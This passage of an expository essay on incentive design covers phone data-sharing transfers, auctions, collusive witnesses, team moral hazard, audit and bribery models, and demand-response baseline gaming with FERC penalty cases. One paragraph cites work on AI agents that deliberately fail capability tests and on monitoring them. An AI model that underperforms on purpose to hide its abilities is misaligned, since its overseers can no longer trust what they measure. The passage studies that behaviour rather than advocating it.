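The term in square brackets is the difference between phone 1's actual cost under the allocation and the cost to a phone in the reported state. It is zero for an honest phone, but not necessarily for one that lies. The published proof mistakenly omits this term. It then argues that honesty is best because W is lowest at the true state, but W falls when a phone claims a smaller deficit.

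The last-slot example shows both errors. In the table, W is the sum of the four phones' squared deficits at the end of the frame.

| Deficit that phone 1 claims | Who sends the last chunk | W | Omitted term | Phone 1's real cost, before subtracting H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Phone 1 | 115.1 | +7.8 | 122.9 |
| 2 (the truth) | Phone 1 | 122.9 | 0 | 122.9 |
| 5 | Phone 2 | 147.6 | −20.7 | 126.9 |

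Phone 1 does best by reporting its deficit truthfully. Based on W alone, it should claim a deficit of 0 and save 7.8, but the omitted term exactly cancels this saving.

The same repair works whenever the cluster and the phone prefer the same allocation for every possible report. In that case, W(r) is the sum of V(a*(r), r₁) and the cost to the other phones that phone 1 meets. The first part cancels against the omitted term, and phone 1 is left with

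V(a*(r), θ₁) + (cost to the others under a*(r)) − H(r₋₁)

If its later reports follow on from today's, this is the real total cost of the allocations its reports lead to, so the ordinary Groves argument for honesty applies.

If a* and ã differ, the cancellation fails, because the phone incurs its cost under a* while W includes the others' costs under ã. Truthful reporting is then best only if a false report changes the gap between real and reported cost by about the same amount under both allocations, which the model doesn't guarantee.

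A two-frame example shows what can go wrong. Suppose phone 1 will stay for exactly one more frame, in which it is sure to get its block, and again consider only the last slot. If phone 1 misses its block in the current frame, it loses 4.9 in that frame and another 4.8 in the next because its deficit is higher, for a total of 9.7. The total calculated from a reported deficit of d is 4d + 1.7.

1. The cluster compares the costs for today, which are 4.9 for phone 1 and 8.9 for phone 2. It tells phone 1 to send.
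2. Phone 1's own view compares 9.7 with 8.9, because it ignores phone 2's future. It would have phone 2 send.
3. W therefore assumes that phone 2 sends, and so does H. The difference between H and the others' part of W is zero, and the transfer comes to phone 1's own reported loss from missing the block, which is 9.7.
4. If phone 1 claims a deficit of 3.9, it is still below phone 2's 4, so it still has to send. Its transfer rises to 4 × 3.9 + 1.7 = 17.3.

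Phone 1's actual loss is 9.7 whether or not it lies, so the lie earns it 7.6. The formula pays phone 1 the amount it claims, so it has a reason to inflate the claim, just as a bidder who pays its own bid has a reason to bid below its true value.

The example uses the same formula as the model but is simpler, because phones in the model stay for a random time. The future matters far more in the model because an average stay lasts 2,000 frames. So honesty is a dominant strategy if the two allocations coincide, but the proof does not establish this otherwise.

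In the example, the planner could restore truthful reporting by counting both frames for phone 2 as well. Phone 2 would then lose 17.7 from a missed block. Phone 1 would still send, and would receive 17.7 for any reported deficit below 4.

The lead author's dissertation, *In Pursuit of Desirable Equilibria in Large Scale Networked Systems* (Li, 2016), gives the same transfer and repeats the proof with the same step, so it does not close the gap.

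### What the tablets showed

Li and colleagues built the system on four Google Nexus 7 tablets, after modifying Android so that cellular and Wi-Fi connections could work at the same time. A desktop computer sent the tablets chunks of a music file, and a monitor recorded what happened. There was no central scheduler, so each tablet waited a short random time before broadcasting. Tablets that could not complete the block waited least, those with chunks to spare waited a little longer, and the rest waited in proportion to their deficits. This shortcut changed the achieved value by about 10–15%.

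Tablets that each downloaded an average of four chunks over cellular could play more than 95% of blocks. A tablet streaming alone needs all ten chunks, so sharing cut cellular use by 60%.

Four is the crucial number because a phone with four chunks can spare two, so four such phones fill the eight slots exactly and all complete the block. This leaves no margin if the chunks arrive unevenly. If each phone independently gets three, four or five chunks with equal probability, as Li and colleagues assume when they calculate the transfers, the cluster has fewer than the sixteen chunks it needs in 31 cases out of 81. Even under the best allocation, a phone would miss one block in nine, and its deficit would rise by about 0.06 per frame, or about 120 over an average stay. Li and colleagues report deficits between 0 and 13, which are hard to reconcile with those inputs, so their figure for the average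 transfer is at best a rough estimate.

The experiment tested whether sharing works when the software cooperates. It did not test whether self-interested users would report honestly, because Li and colleagues left the payments for a future full implementation.

### Whether the savings cover the payments

The transfers in this system are never negative, according to Li and colleagues, so phones never have to pay. This is because a phone can refuse to take part and still listen. Broadcasts reach every phone nearby, and a phone that never sends doesn't have to give up a block. To satisfy the participation constraint, the scheme has to make sharing at least as good as listening for free.

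The average transfer comes to 18,039 units of deficit cost over a phone's stay, calculated with a cost that rises in a straight line. Li and colleagues convert this into money in four steps:

1. Cellular data costs 10 dollars per gigabyte. Streaming music alone for an average stay of 1,000 seconds therefore costs 31.25 cents.
2. Sharing saves 60% of that, or 18.75 cents. This is about 0.0094 cents per frame.
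3. They assume that a phone with a deficit of 15 gets no benefit from a frame. One unit of deficit then costs a fifteenth of 0.0094 cents.
4. At this rate, the average transfer is worth 11.26 cents, which is less than the 18.75 cents saved.

The comparison depends heavily on the third step. The calculation defines the cost of a deficit as a fraction of the saving, so the price of data cancels out and only the 15 matters. The transfer is 18,039 out of a possible 15 × 2,000 = 30,000, or 60% of the saving. The video example in the same paper has the same ratio, 36 cents needed for 60 cents saved. If listeners lost all benefit at a deficit of 9 instead of 15, the transfers would use up the entire saving.

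To fund the transfers, each phone would put the average amount, for example 36 cents for a video, in escrow with the monitor when it joins. The transfers would return this amount on average, so the budget would balance in expectation, though any one phone could get back more or less than it put in.

However, the deposit gives phones less reason to join, because on average it takes back the money that made sharing better than listening for free. A phone that pays no deposit and sends nothing can still receive eight chunks per block and needs only two from the cellular network. The comparison of 11.26 cents for sharing with 18.75 cents for streaming alone is therefore the right one only if the cluster can shut out phones that have not paid, such as by encrypting the broadcasts.

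### Selling a download or a relay

Phones can also share their connections when their owners watch different videos. *Multi-Dimensional Auction Mechanisms for Crowdsourced Mobile Video Streaming* (Tang, Pang and colleagues, 2017) describes an auction in which a phone that is ready to download offers the opportunity to its neighbours. Each neighbour bids a video quality and a price, which the auction combines into a score. The winner pays according to the runner-up's score. Each neighbour does best by bidding honestly, and each download opportunity goes to its most valuable use.

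Tang and colleagues found, as with the taxi station, that a series of efficient auctions need not be efficient overall. If the phone selling the download has a poor connection, its neighbours may do better to wait for another seller, so the system lets users hold back under certain rules. In simulations based on real traces, sharing raised welfare by 48.6% on average compared with every phone streaming alone. In a demonstration with small Raspberry Pi computers, the users who helped gained 15.5% and those who received help gained 35.4%. Unlike the streaming cluster, this system needs no outside subsidy, because the user who receives a video segment pays the one who downloads it.

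A device can also earn money by relaying someone else's signal. In *Multi-Attribute Auctions for Efficient Operation of Non-Cooperative Relaying Systems* (2024), potential relays offer combinations of transmission time and power. If the winner received the exact terms of the second-best offer, much as in an ordinary second-price auction, a relay could gain by changing the mix of time and power in its offer, so the auction would not be incentive compatible. The paper instead converts the second-best offer into the equally attractive terms that an honest relay would have proposed, which makes honest bidding a dominant strategy.

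### When the monitors also have something to gain

Large networks already pay people to share their connections. Helium runs a network of wireless hotspots owned by members of the public, and reports more than 40,000 sites that carry over 49 terabytes of data a day. According to Helium Mobile's *Phone Plan*, owners earn rewards when their hotspots carry subscribers' data, which a meter can measure. New hotspots first carry traffic for the large carriers for free, so the carriers can learn which locations are worth paying for.

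Paying for coverage is harder. Coverage means that a hotspot is where its owner says it is and provides a signal there. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) describes Helium's method, proof-of-coverage, which relies on reports from witnesses. These witnesses may be other owners with something to gain. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) notes that such networks cannot verify exact positions if participants collude. It suggests using more witnesses or assigning them at random, so that outsiders are more likely to check a dishonest group.

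*Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) works out when a planner can do without a trusted monitor. One device has a private state, such as its location. Several observers each receive a signal from the device and report what they received. The observers also care only about their own payments. The device can lie about its state and distort the signals.

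A device can distort distance measurements in only one direction. Observers estimate its distance by timing its replies, so it can seem farther away by replying late. It cannot seem closer, because it cannot reply before the message reaches it.

Suppose two observers stand at kilometres 0 and 10 of a straight road. A device can seem farther from an observer by delaying its reply, but it cannot seem nearer than it is. A device at kilometre 4 is 4 km from the first observer and 6 km from the second, so it cannot pass for one at kilometre 7, which would be only 3 km from the second. A device at kilometre 12 is 12 km and 2 km away, and it can pass for one at kilometre 15 by delaying both replies until it seems to be 15 km and 5 km away.

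Milionis and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. A planner can get truthful locations if and only if the device is certain to be inside the area that the observers surround. More broadly, honesty can be a strict equilibrium only if no two states can produce exactly the same signals. Where this condition holds, payments based on comparing the participants' reports make honesty an equilibrium, and any less informative equilibrium pays the participants less in total. If one of the observers might be honest regardless of the payments, the honest equilibrium is the only one.

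These payments don't generally withstand collusion. For example, one owner may run both a device and some of its observers under different names. Milionis and colleagues conclude that networks have to deal with collusion by other means, such as restricting who can join. The streaming cluster has the same problem if one listener's phone is also the monitor.

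## Team members whose separate work is hard to observe

The monitor in a streaming cluster can identify which phone sent each chunk, but in many teams only the joint result is visible. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the example of two people lifting heavy cargo into a truck together. The day's load shows their combined output, but not how hard each of them worked. Alchian and Demsetz thought that firms exist partly because such teams need somebody to watch them. That person's value depends on how badly the team would do unsupervised.

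Suppose two partners choose efforts e₁ and e₂. Their output is worth e₁ + e₂, and partner i bears a cost of eᵢ²/2. Both partners know these costs, so neither has a private state to report, and the only problem is hidden action.

### Why no way of sharing the output is enough

If the partners split the output equally, each earns only half a unit from an extra unit of effort. Each therefore works until the marginal cost of effort, e, reaches ½. Output is then 1 and the costs are ⅛ each, so the surplus is 0.75. If each worked 1, output would be 2, the costs would be ½ each and the surplus would be 1. The partners would therefore pay up to 0.25 for a monitor who solved the problem. Larger teams lose far more. Ten partners with equal shares would each work 0.1 and have a surplus of 0.95 instead of 5.

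Unequal shares do not help. A partner who received the whole output would work 1, but the other would do nothing, and the surplus would be 0.5. Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no rule that always pays out exactly the output can make the best efforts an equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmström's article, gives a full proof. For the two partners it works like this:

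1. Suppose both are meant to work 1, and output turns out to be 1.9 instead of 2. Either partner could have caused this by working 0.9, which would have saved that partner 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095.
2. To deter partner 1, the rule must cut partner 1's pay by at least 0.095 when output is 1.9. It must do the same to partner 2, because nobody knows who slacked.
3. Total pay must therefore fall by at least 0.19. But output has fallen by only 0.1, so a rule that pays out exactly the output can cut total pay by only 0.1.

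Border points out that a shorter proof with calculus covers only smooth sharing rules, while this one also covers rules with sudden jumps.

### An outsider who keeps the output

The proof fails if the partners are allowed to receive less than they produce. Suppose each gets 1 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. A partner who expects the other to work 1 gains 0.5 by doing the same and cannot gain anything by working less. Both work 1 and together receive the whole output.

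If output came to 1.9, however, the partners would want to share it instead of throwing it away, so they would not take the threat seriously. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains that they need to promise the output to an outsider if it falls below the target, because the outsider will insist on getting it. In Holmström's account, this is the role of the head of a firm, who runs a payment scheme that does not balance and does not need to watch anyone.

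Rasmusen warns that the outsider profits when the team fails. In the example, the outsider could secretly pay partner 1 one unit to work 0.99. Partner 1 would end up with 0.51 instead of 0.50, the outsider would keep 0.99, and partner 2 would get nothing for their work.

The good outcome is also only one of several equilibria. If each partner expects the other to do nothing, neither will work, since reaching the target alone would cost a partner 2 and earn them 1. Efforts of 1.4 and 0.6 are also an equilibrium, with a surplus of 0.84.

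Baik explains in lecture slides that the target works because even a little shirking by any one member forfeits the whole reward. Random variation in output removes this effect. Suppose luck adds an amount between −1 and 1 to the output, with all amounts equally likely. An extra unit of effort then raises the chance of reaching the target by only one half. A partner who expects the other to work 1 does best to work ½, and a partner who expects ½ does best not to work at all. A bonus of 2 each would make full effort an equilibrium again. The outsider would pay out 4 half of the time, keep the output the other half, and break even on average, but would need money of its own to cover the payouts.

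Rasmusen found a rule that needs no outsider if the partners dislike risk. If output falls short, a coin toss decides which partner pays the other a large sum. What they receive in total always equals the output. A risk-neutral partner would care only about the average, half the output, and would still choose an effort of ½. A risk-averse partner would rather work than face the toss, and Rasmusen proves that a rule of this kind secures the best efforts if the partners are risk averse enough or can lose enough. In larger teams, the rule that works in the widest range of cases punishes everyone except one randomly chosen member, who collects everything, because this is the riskiest gamble available.

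Here too the partners would want to call off the punishment after output fell short. Rasmusen suggests holding the draw after the work is done but before anyone knows the output. An honest partner has no reason to object, since the punishment will not apply. Anyone who objects must therefore have shirked.

### A monitor who sees every partner's effort

None of this is necessary if a monitor can measure each partner's effort. If each partner receives 1 per unit of their own effort, each gains e − e²/2, which is largest at e = 1, and the payments add up to the output. Holmström (1979), in an earlier article on moral hazard, notes that a contract can penalise any wrong action under complete monitoring, but that such monitoring is generally impossible or too expensive.

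Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, study a regulator who sees every agent's "state", which in this paper means the action the agent is currently taking. No one has to report anything, so the transfers only have to steer what agents do. They must add up to zero and leave no agent worse off than without the scheme. For the two partners, a suitable transfer would start from the equal split and have the one who worked less pay the other partner half the difference in effort.

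In one of the paper's examples, two agents left to themselves choose actions of 4 and 0, with payoffs of 0 and −16. The total payoff would be highest if the second agent chose 2, but the payoffs would then be 12 and −20, so the second agent would refuse. If the first agent pays the second 8, both end up 4 better off than before. The transfers vary with the agents' actions so that neither gains by moving away from the target. The regulator needs to know the payoffs to set these transfers, and in most of the earlier cases agents could misreport their payoffs.

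The regulator can always steer agents to the highest total payoff in this way. If the regulator gives some agents' payoffs more weight than others', the targets it can reach depend on the number of agents. With three or more, it can reach any target whose total payoff is at least as high as at the start. With two, it must give one agent whatever it takes from the other, which rules out many targets. Favouring one agent can also shift the target so far that the total payoff is no higher than at the start, and then nobody can gain, including the favoured agent.

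### Checking only some reports

Measuring everyone's effort may cost more than the 0.25 it is worth to the partners. A cheaper way is to let people report and to check some of the reports. Suppose a false report gains G if it goes unnoticed, the monitor catches it with probability q, and a liar who is caught pays a fine F. Honesty is best if

qF ≥ (1 − q)G

With G = 8 and q = 0.1, the fine must be at least 72. Less frequent checks require much larger fines.

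| Chance of catching a lie | Smallest fine that deters a lie worth 8 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 |
| 25% | 24 |
| 10% | 72 |
| 1% | 792 |

A planner who could set any fine would hardly need to check anyone. But some agents cannot pay large fines, as with the contractors whose pay depended on observed success, and the law may forbid such fines. Large fines also punish people who meant no harm. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, note that people may misreport by mistake, or because they don't see why honesty is in their interest. The monitor must catch one lie in four if the largest permissible fine is 24, and every lie if no fine is possible and a liar only loses the gain.

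### An exam that students grade themselves

Meir and colleagues study how few checks a planner needs when fines are limited. In their main example, students take an exam at home and report their own scores, from 0 to 1. The teacher can retest some of them in class. The paper requires that honesty be a dominant strategy, that an honest student never get less than their true score, and that no grade fall below −ξ, where ξ is the largest permissible penalty. The teacher wants to retest few students and give grades close to the true scores.

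Their scheme has a cutoff γ. A student who claims γ or less gets γ, and the teacher never checks the claim. A student who claims a higher score t gets t, but the teacher checks the claim with probability

(t − γ)/(t + ξ)

and gives −ξ to anyone whose claim is false. Suppose γ is 0.6 and ξ is 0. The teacher then checks a quarter of the students who claim 0.8. A weak student who claims 0.8 gets it three times out of four and otherwise gets 0, for an average of 0.6. The student could have had 0.6 without lying. The checks are just frequent enough to make every false claim worth exactly γ. This is the rule for fines again, since a liar stands to gain t − γ and to lose γ + ξ.

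Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme meeting the three requirements can beat this family. For any such scheme, some cutoff gives at least as low a rate of checking and at least as little overgrading, whatever the distribution of scores. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choices look like this:

| Cutoff | Average overgrading | Students checked if the lowest grade is 0 | Students checked if the lowest grade is −1 |
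|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 48% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2% | 1% |

Real scores bunch together more, so the teacher can check fewer students. With 2022 scores from the SAT, an American college admissions test, the teacher could keep average overgrading below 5% by checking 20% of students. The paper also applies the scheme to American incomes in 2013, treating a person's tax rate as the grade. Nobody would audit people who reported being in the top bracket. If cheaters lost their whole income, auditing 30% of the population would keep everyone honest, and nobody would pay too little tax. If the top rate were capped at 25%, auditing 14.6% would be enough, and the average tax rate would be only 0.3 percentage points too low.

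The teacher can choose good cutoffs without knowing the distribution of scores by basing each student's cutoff on the other students' claims, so no student can influence their own cutoff. With n students, this adds at most 1/n to the average overgrading and requires no extra checks.

The two partners could use the same rule for effort. With a cutoff of 0.5, a partner who does nothing gets 0.5 without a check, and a partner who works 1 and reports it gets 1 at a cost of 0.5, so working is just worthwhile. If the worst penalty is receiving nothing, the monitor has to check half of the claims of 1. If the monitor can fine a liar 8, checking one claim in eighteen is enough.

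All of this assumes that a check reveals the truth. If a good student may have a bad day, the teacher cannot treat every gap between claim and retest as a lie. Meir and colleagues then let the honest student's grade hold up only on average. In their simplest scheme, the teacher checks a claim of c with probability c. Students who escape the check get c + ¼, and those who are retested get 2s − ¾, where s is the retest score. A student whose average score is t can expect

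(1 − c)(c + ¼) + c(2t − ¾) = ¼ + 2ct − c²

which is largest at c = t. With evenly spread scores, the teacher checks half the students and overgrades by 1/12 on average. If checks were exact, the cutoff scheme with the same lowest grade and the same overgrading would check only about 11%. The paper does not establish whether a better scheme for inexact checks exists.

### Lies that an agent cannot tell

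The planner needs no audits or fines to prevent a lie that an agent cannot tell. For example, an agent cannot pass off a worn-out machine as sound if the machine has to pass a test that it would fail. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) analyses agents whose possible messages depend on their true state.

Limits on how far agents can misreport can undermine the principle that a planner need only consider schemes in which everyone reports honestly. Suppose applicants have low, middle or high skill, and each can pass for someone one level higher. The planner wants to admit the middle and high applicants. A scheme that relies on honest reports has to admit those who report middle, so the low applicants will report middle too. But if the planner admits only those who report high, the middle applicants will get in by exaggerating, and the low applicants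 will be kept out because they can't pass for high.

Green and Laffont worked out when honest schemes are still enough. The condition is that if one agent can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. Wittman and a co-author (2001) suggested that this may be too restrictive. They show that limits on lying, combined with transfers, may allow a buyer and a seller to make every worthwhile trade when this would otherwise be impossible. In *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, Deneckere and Severinov (2008) let agents send several messages together, each a partial proof of their state, and extend the revelation principle to this setting.

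Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, applies partial verification to AI systems that carry out tasks over time. A system can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one beyond its ability. Tian assumes Green and Laffont's condition and proves that the planner then needs to consider only schemes in which the system reports its type honestly and follows the recommended action. The scheme has to secure honesty and obedience together, as with a contractor who overstates its skill.

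When agents can only understate their abilities, the planner only has to make sure that no agent gains by hiding an ability. This is hard if the planner restricts more capable agents more tightly. Tian therefore separates what an agent can do from what the planner permits it to do, such as which tools it may use. The planner can then reward honest reports with future permissions.

Tian also separates verification, which limits what an agent can claim, from monitoring, which produces evidence about the agent's characteristics and actions. More informative monitoring never leaves the planner worse off, because the planner can always ignore the extra information. But publishing all the evidence may do harm, because it changes how the planner will treat the agent later, which may weaken the agent's incentive to behave well now.

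### A monitor who takes bribes

The usefulness of an audit depends on the auditor. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; journal version 1986) studies an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In its example, the worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner cannot judge their quality directly, so the supervisor inspects a sample and reports to the owner.

If the supervisor and the worker cannot make secret deals, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage and tie the worker's pay to the supervisor's report. Because the wage is fixed, the supervisor has nothing to gain from a false report.

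A fixed wage no longer keeps the supervisor honest if the worker can pay the supervisor secretly. A worker who loses pay for each reported fault will offer the supervisor part of that money to leave the fault out. The owner could reward the supervisor for finding faults, but the supervisor could pass the reward back to the worker. Together they will send whichever report makes their combined pay largest. Tirole shows that in this example the owner can learn nothing from the supervisor at any price, and would do better not to hire one.

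Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers. Tirole expects that the hidden payments will usually be favours, not money.

The fines in the audit example make bribery more tempting. A liar who gained 8 and faces a fine of 72 would pay the monitor up to 80 to keep quiet. When the fine is just large enough to deter lying, the largest bribe a liar would pay is G/q, so halving the number of checks doubles the bribe that a monitor must turn down.

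### What keeps a monitor honest

The planner could promise the monitor 80 for proving a lie. It could fund this reward from the fine and the recovered gain, and would never have to pay it if everyone was honest. The reward also discourages deals made in advance, because a monitor who had agreed to overlook a lie would gain more by exposing it.

This works only if the monitor cannot forge evidence, even if they can hide it. Otherwise a reward of 80 would give the monitor a reason to accuse honest people. Economists call evidence that can be hidden but not forged hard information. Vafaï (2017) models a supervisor who can suppress proof of low effort for a bribe but cannot invent any. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that if the reports of a supervisor who monitors effort are hard information, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra.

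A monitor must also make the effort to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) consider workers who pay the supervisor to stop monitoring, so that there is no evidence to hide. The employer can prevent this by widening the gap between what it pays the supervisor for a report with evidence and for one without. It can ignore the problem if monitoring takes little effort and is likely to find evidence.

When the monitor's evidence is easy to forge, the owner needs another source of information. Tirole notes that an owner who can observe some outcome related to quality can tie the monitor's pay to it. In the extreme case, a risk-neutral monitor receives everything the work earns and pays the owner a fixed sum, so collusion costs the owner nothing. Tirole relates this to Alchian and Demsetz's idea that the monitor should keep whatever remains after the team is paid.

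Suppose the two partners hire such a monitor, who pays each of them slightly more than 0.5 for an effort of 1 and keeps the rest. A partner could offer the monitor about 0.5, the cost of that effort, to be allowed to do nothing, but the monitor would refuse because output would fall by 1. The monitor could still falsely claim that a partner had shirked to avoid paying them. The partners can disprove this if they can see that output was 2, so they need access to the accounts.

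Even a large reward for evidence fails if the monitor and the agent trust each other to keep a bargain. Together they gain 8 from every lie the monitor conceals, and people who will work together for years have good reason to keep their promises. Tirole concludes that long relationships inside an organisation have a drawback, and he sees this as one reason why firms hire outside consultants and some governments move civil servants from post to post.

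## Electricity customers paid to use less power

In demand response, a grid operator pays customers to use less electricity when power is scarce. The operator pays for the difference between a customer's actual use and its baseline, which is what it would have used without the payment. A meter records actual use reliably and almost exactly, but it can't record the baseline because that use never happened. Only the customer has a good idea of what the baseline is.

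A grid operator can measure only how much power flowed. Even afterwards, it cannot tell how much the customer cut, whereas the planner who hired a digger could find out later whether the well had water.

### Why a little inflation always pays

A common method is to estimate the baseline from the customer's own past use. Suppose the operator pays a reward of r for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) below the customer's average over the previous n days. A customer normally uses power up to the point where one more kWh is worth just what it costs. Going slightly past that point therefore loses almost nothing. If each further kWh is worth s less than the one before, using x kWh too much loses sx²/2. A customer who does this on all n days raises its baseline by x and gains

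rx − nsx²/2

For any positive reward, the first term is larger than the second when x is small enough. The gain is largest at x = r/(ns), which is positive.

For example, a customer pays 15 cents per kWh and uses 20 kWh in an afternoon, and each additional kWh is worth 5 cents less to it than the one before. The reward is 50 cents for each kWh the customer cuts below its average use over ten days. When the operator calls for a cut, the customer gives up every kWh worth less than 65 cents, the price plus the reward. That is 10 kWh, so an honest customer receives 5 dollars.

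| Extra use on each of the ten days | Cost to the customer | Extra reward | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kWh | 0.25 cents | 5 cents | 4.75 cents |
| 1 kWh | 25 cents | 50 cents | 25 cents |
| 2 kWh | 1 dollar | 1 dollar | 0 |

The customer gains most by wasting 1 kWh a day, and the operator then pays for 11 kWh instead of 10. If the same baseline applies to five events, the best amount to waste rises to 5 kWh a day. If the customer is unsure whether an event will happen, the best amount falls, but never to zero.

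Some operators make this easier by adjusting the average for conditions on the day. According to *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017), California's grid operator averages ten similar days, then scales the result up or down by as much as 20%, depending on the customer's use a couple of hours before the event. If the customer in the example also normally uses 20 kWh in those hours, it can use 24 instead, which costs it 40 cents and adds 2 dollars to its reward.

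Paying a customer r(b − q) for using q kWh against a baseline of b is equivalent to giving the customer rb and charging an extra r for every kWh used. The extra charge makes the customer cut use. The payment rb corresponds to the term h in a Groves transfer, which must not depend on the agent's own report. Setting b to an average of the customer's past use breaks that rule. Charging 65 cents per kWh during the event would produce the same cut without a baseline. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* that such pricing needs more complex metering and that customers may not respond to it.

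### Two paper mills and a baseball park

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, has punished several companies over their baselines. Two were paper mills in Maine that joined a programme run by New England's grid operator. The operator set a new customer's baseline from its purchases of grid power between 7 am and 6 pm on its first five business days. After that, the baseline followed the customer's actual use, excluding any day when the operator had accepted the customer's offer to cut. A customer whose offers were accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

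Rumford Paper normally generated nearly all its own electricity. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), it turned its generator down in July 2007 during the five days used to measure its normal purchases. On those days its purchases rose to 30–45 megawatts (MW) just before 7 am and fell to 5–10 MW just after 6 pm. The extra power cost $120,000, which the company expected to recover within a week. It then went back to generating its own power and offered a reduction every working day at the lowest permitted price, so that the operator would almost always accept. Over six months, electricity customers in New England paid $3.34 million for reductions that never took place.

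A consultant, Competitive Energy Services, had devised the plan and took 5% of the revenue. Rumford's managers repeatedly asked the consultant whether the plan was legitimate, and the firm assured them it was. FERC (2013) held the consultant and its managing partner separately liable.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue did the same thing on a smaller scale. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), it turned a generator down by 3 MW in the same month, at a cost of about 10,000 dollars. The operator paid Lincoln 5,015 dollars for its first day in the programme alone.

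The grid operator's market monitors spotted the pattern and referred both mills to FERC, which opened its investigation in March 2008. The operator had already closed the loophole in February by raising the minimum offer from 50 to 121 dollars per megawatt-hour, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016). Offers would then succeed less often, and baselines would change again.

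The third case involved Enerwise, a company that enrolled customers in a programme run by the grid operator PJM. One customer was the Maryland state authority that runs Baltimore's stadiums. PJM allowed companies to compare a customer's use during an event with its use in the hours around it. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for Enerwise, stadium staff testified that the company had told them to "turn on everything" they could before events. They did so before a test in August 2009, then switched off the stadium lights and air handlers 15 minutes before it began.

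People in Baltimore exposed the scheme in September 2010, when they told PJM that the Orioles' ballpark had its lights on shortly before an emergency event, on a day with no home game. PJM refused to use the same-day comparison for that year's events, and the stadium turned out to have met its commitment under another method, so nobody earned anything from the lights. The profit Enerwise had to give up came from a second generator, which it had enrolled although the stadium could not reliably run both generators at once.

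| | Rumford | Lincoln | Enerwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money received | $2,836,419 | $379,016 | $20,726, for the generator |
| Civil penalty | $10,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $780,000 |
| Outcome | Bankrupt, settled for $3,036,419 in all | Bankrupt, amount left to the bankruptcy court | Also agreed to spend $500,000 on meters and controls |

In the settlements, all three companies accepted the stated facts without admitting or denying fraud. FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2012) had first proposed a penalty of 13.25 million dollars for Rumford. After the bankruptcy, Rumford paid only 200,000 dollars more than it had received. By the rule for random checks, a fine of that size deters such a scheme only if the chance of being caught is about nine in ten. The full 10 million dollar fine would deter it if the chance were about one in five.

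### Customers who state their own baseline

Muthirayan and colleagues propose asking customers for their baselines and then asking only a few of them, chosen at random, to use less power. In the simpler of their two schemes, the operator announces a reward r and a penalty, and each customer states a baseline.

- A customer whom the operator calls receives r for every kWh below its stated baseline.
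- A customer whom the operator does not call pays the penalty for every kWh below its stated baseline. The penalty is at least the retail price e.

Suppose a customer overstates its baseline by 1 kWh. If the operator calls, the customer gains r. If not, it must either pay the penalty or use an extra kWh to live up to its claim, which costs it e. With a chance α of a call, the lie does not pay as long as

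αr ≤ (1 − α)e, or α ≤ e/(r + e)

A customer who understates their baseline gains nothing if they aren't called and loses r if they are. In the paper's example, the retail price is $0.15 per kWh, and customers value their power at between $0.30 and $1.30 per kWh. To be sure that everyone it calls will respond, the operator has to offer $1.15 per kWh on top of the $0.15 that customers save by not buying the power. At that reward, it can call each customer in at most about one event in nine. If it calls them more often, they do best to claim the highest baseline they can.

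Getting truthful reports is expensive here for two reasons. The operator pays everyone enough to satisfy the most reluctant customer, and it has to recruit almost nine customers for each one it calls. The scheme costs 1.51 dollars per kWh saved, assuming 2 dollars per recruit, ten events and an average cut of 5 kWh. By the paper's calculation, no scheme of this kind could cost less than 0.71 dollars per kWh.

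### Adding a pivot-style price

The second scheme lowers the cost by also asking customers how much they value their power. The operator calls customers in order, starting with the lowest value, until it has the reduction it needs. It pays each of them according to the highest value among the customers it would have called if that customer had not taken part.

Suppose the operator needs 10 kWh and four customers can each give up 5 kWh, which they value at 40, 60, 80 and 100 cents per kWh. The operator calls the first two. If either were missing, it would need the third, who would lose 80 cents of value per kWh but save 15 cents on its bill. Each of the first two therefore receives 80 − 15 = 65 cents per kWh, which is also what a pivot payment would be. As with pivot charges, a customer's own report cannot change the price it receives, so here it has no reason to misstate its value.

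The two designs differ when customers can give up different amounts of power. If the third customer can give up only 4 kWh, replacing the first customer's 5 kWh takes those 4 kWh and 1 kWh from the fourth. A pivot payment would be 4 × 65 + 1 × 85 = 345 cents. Muthirayan and colleagues' scheme pays the highest price, 85 cents, for all 5 kWh, which comes to 425 cents.

An ordinary pivot design would still fail because it doesn't prevent customers from reporting false baselines. The first customer could falsely claim that it normally uses 10 kWh, then use nothing, and the operator would credit it with a cut of 10 kWh. The scheme therefore keeps the random calls and the penalty, and sorts customers into groups that can each deliver the whole reduction. It calls the groups with lower values more often. In the example, the cost falls from 1.51 to 0.84 dollars per kWh.

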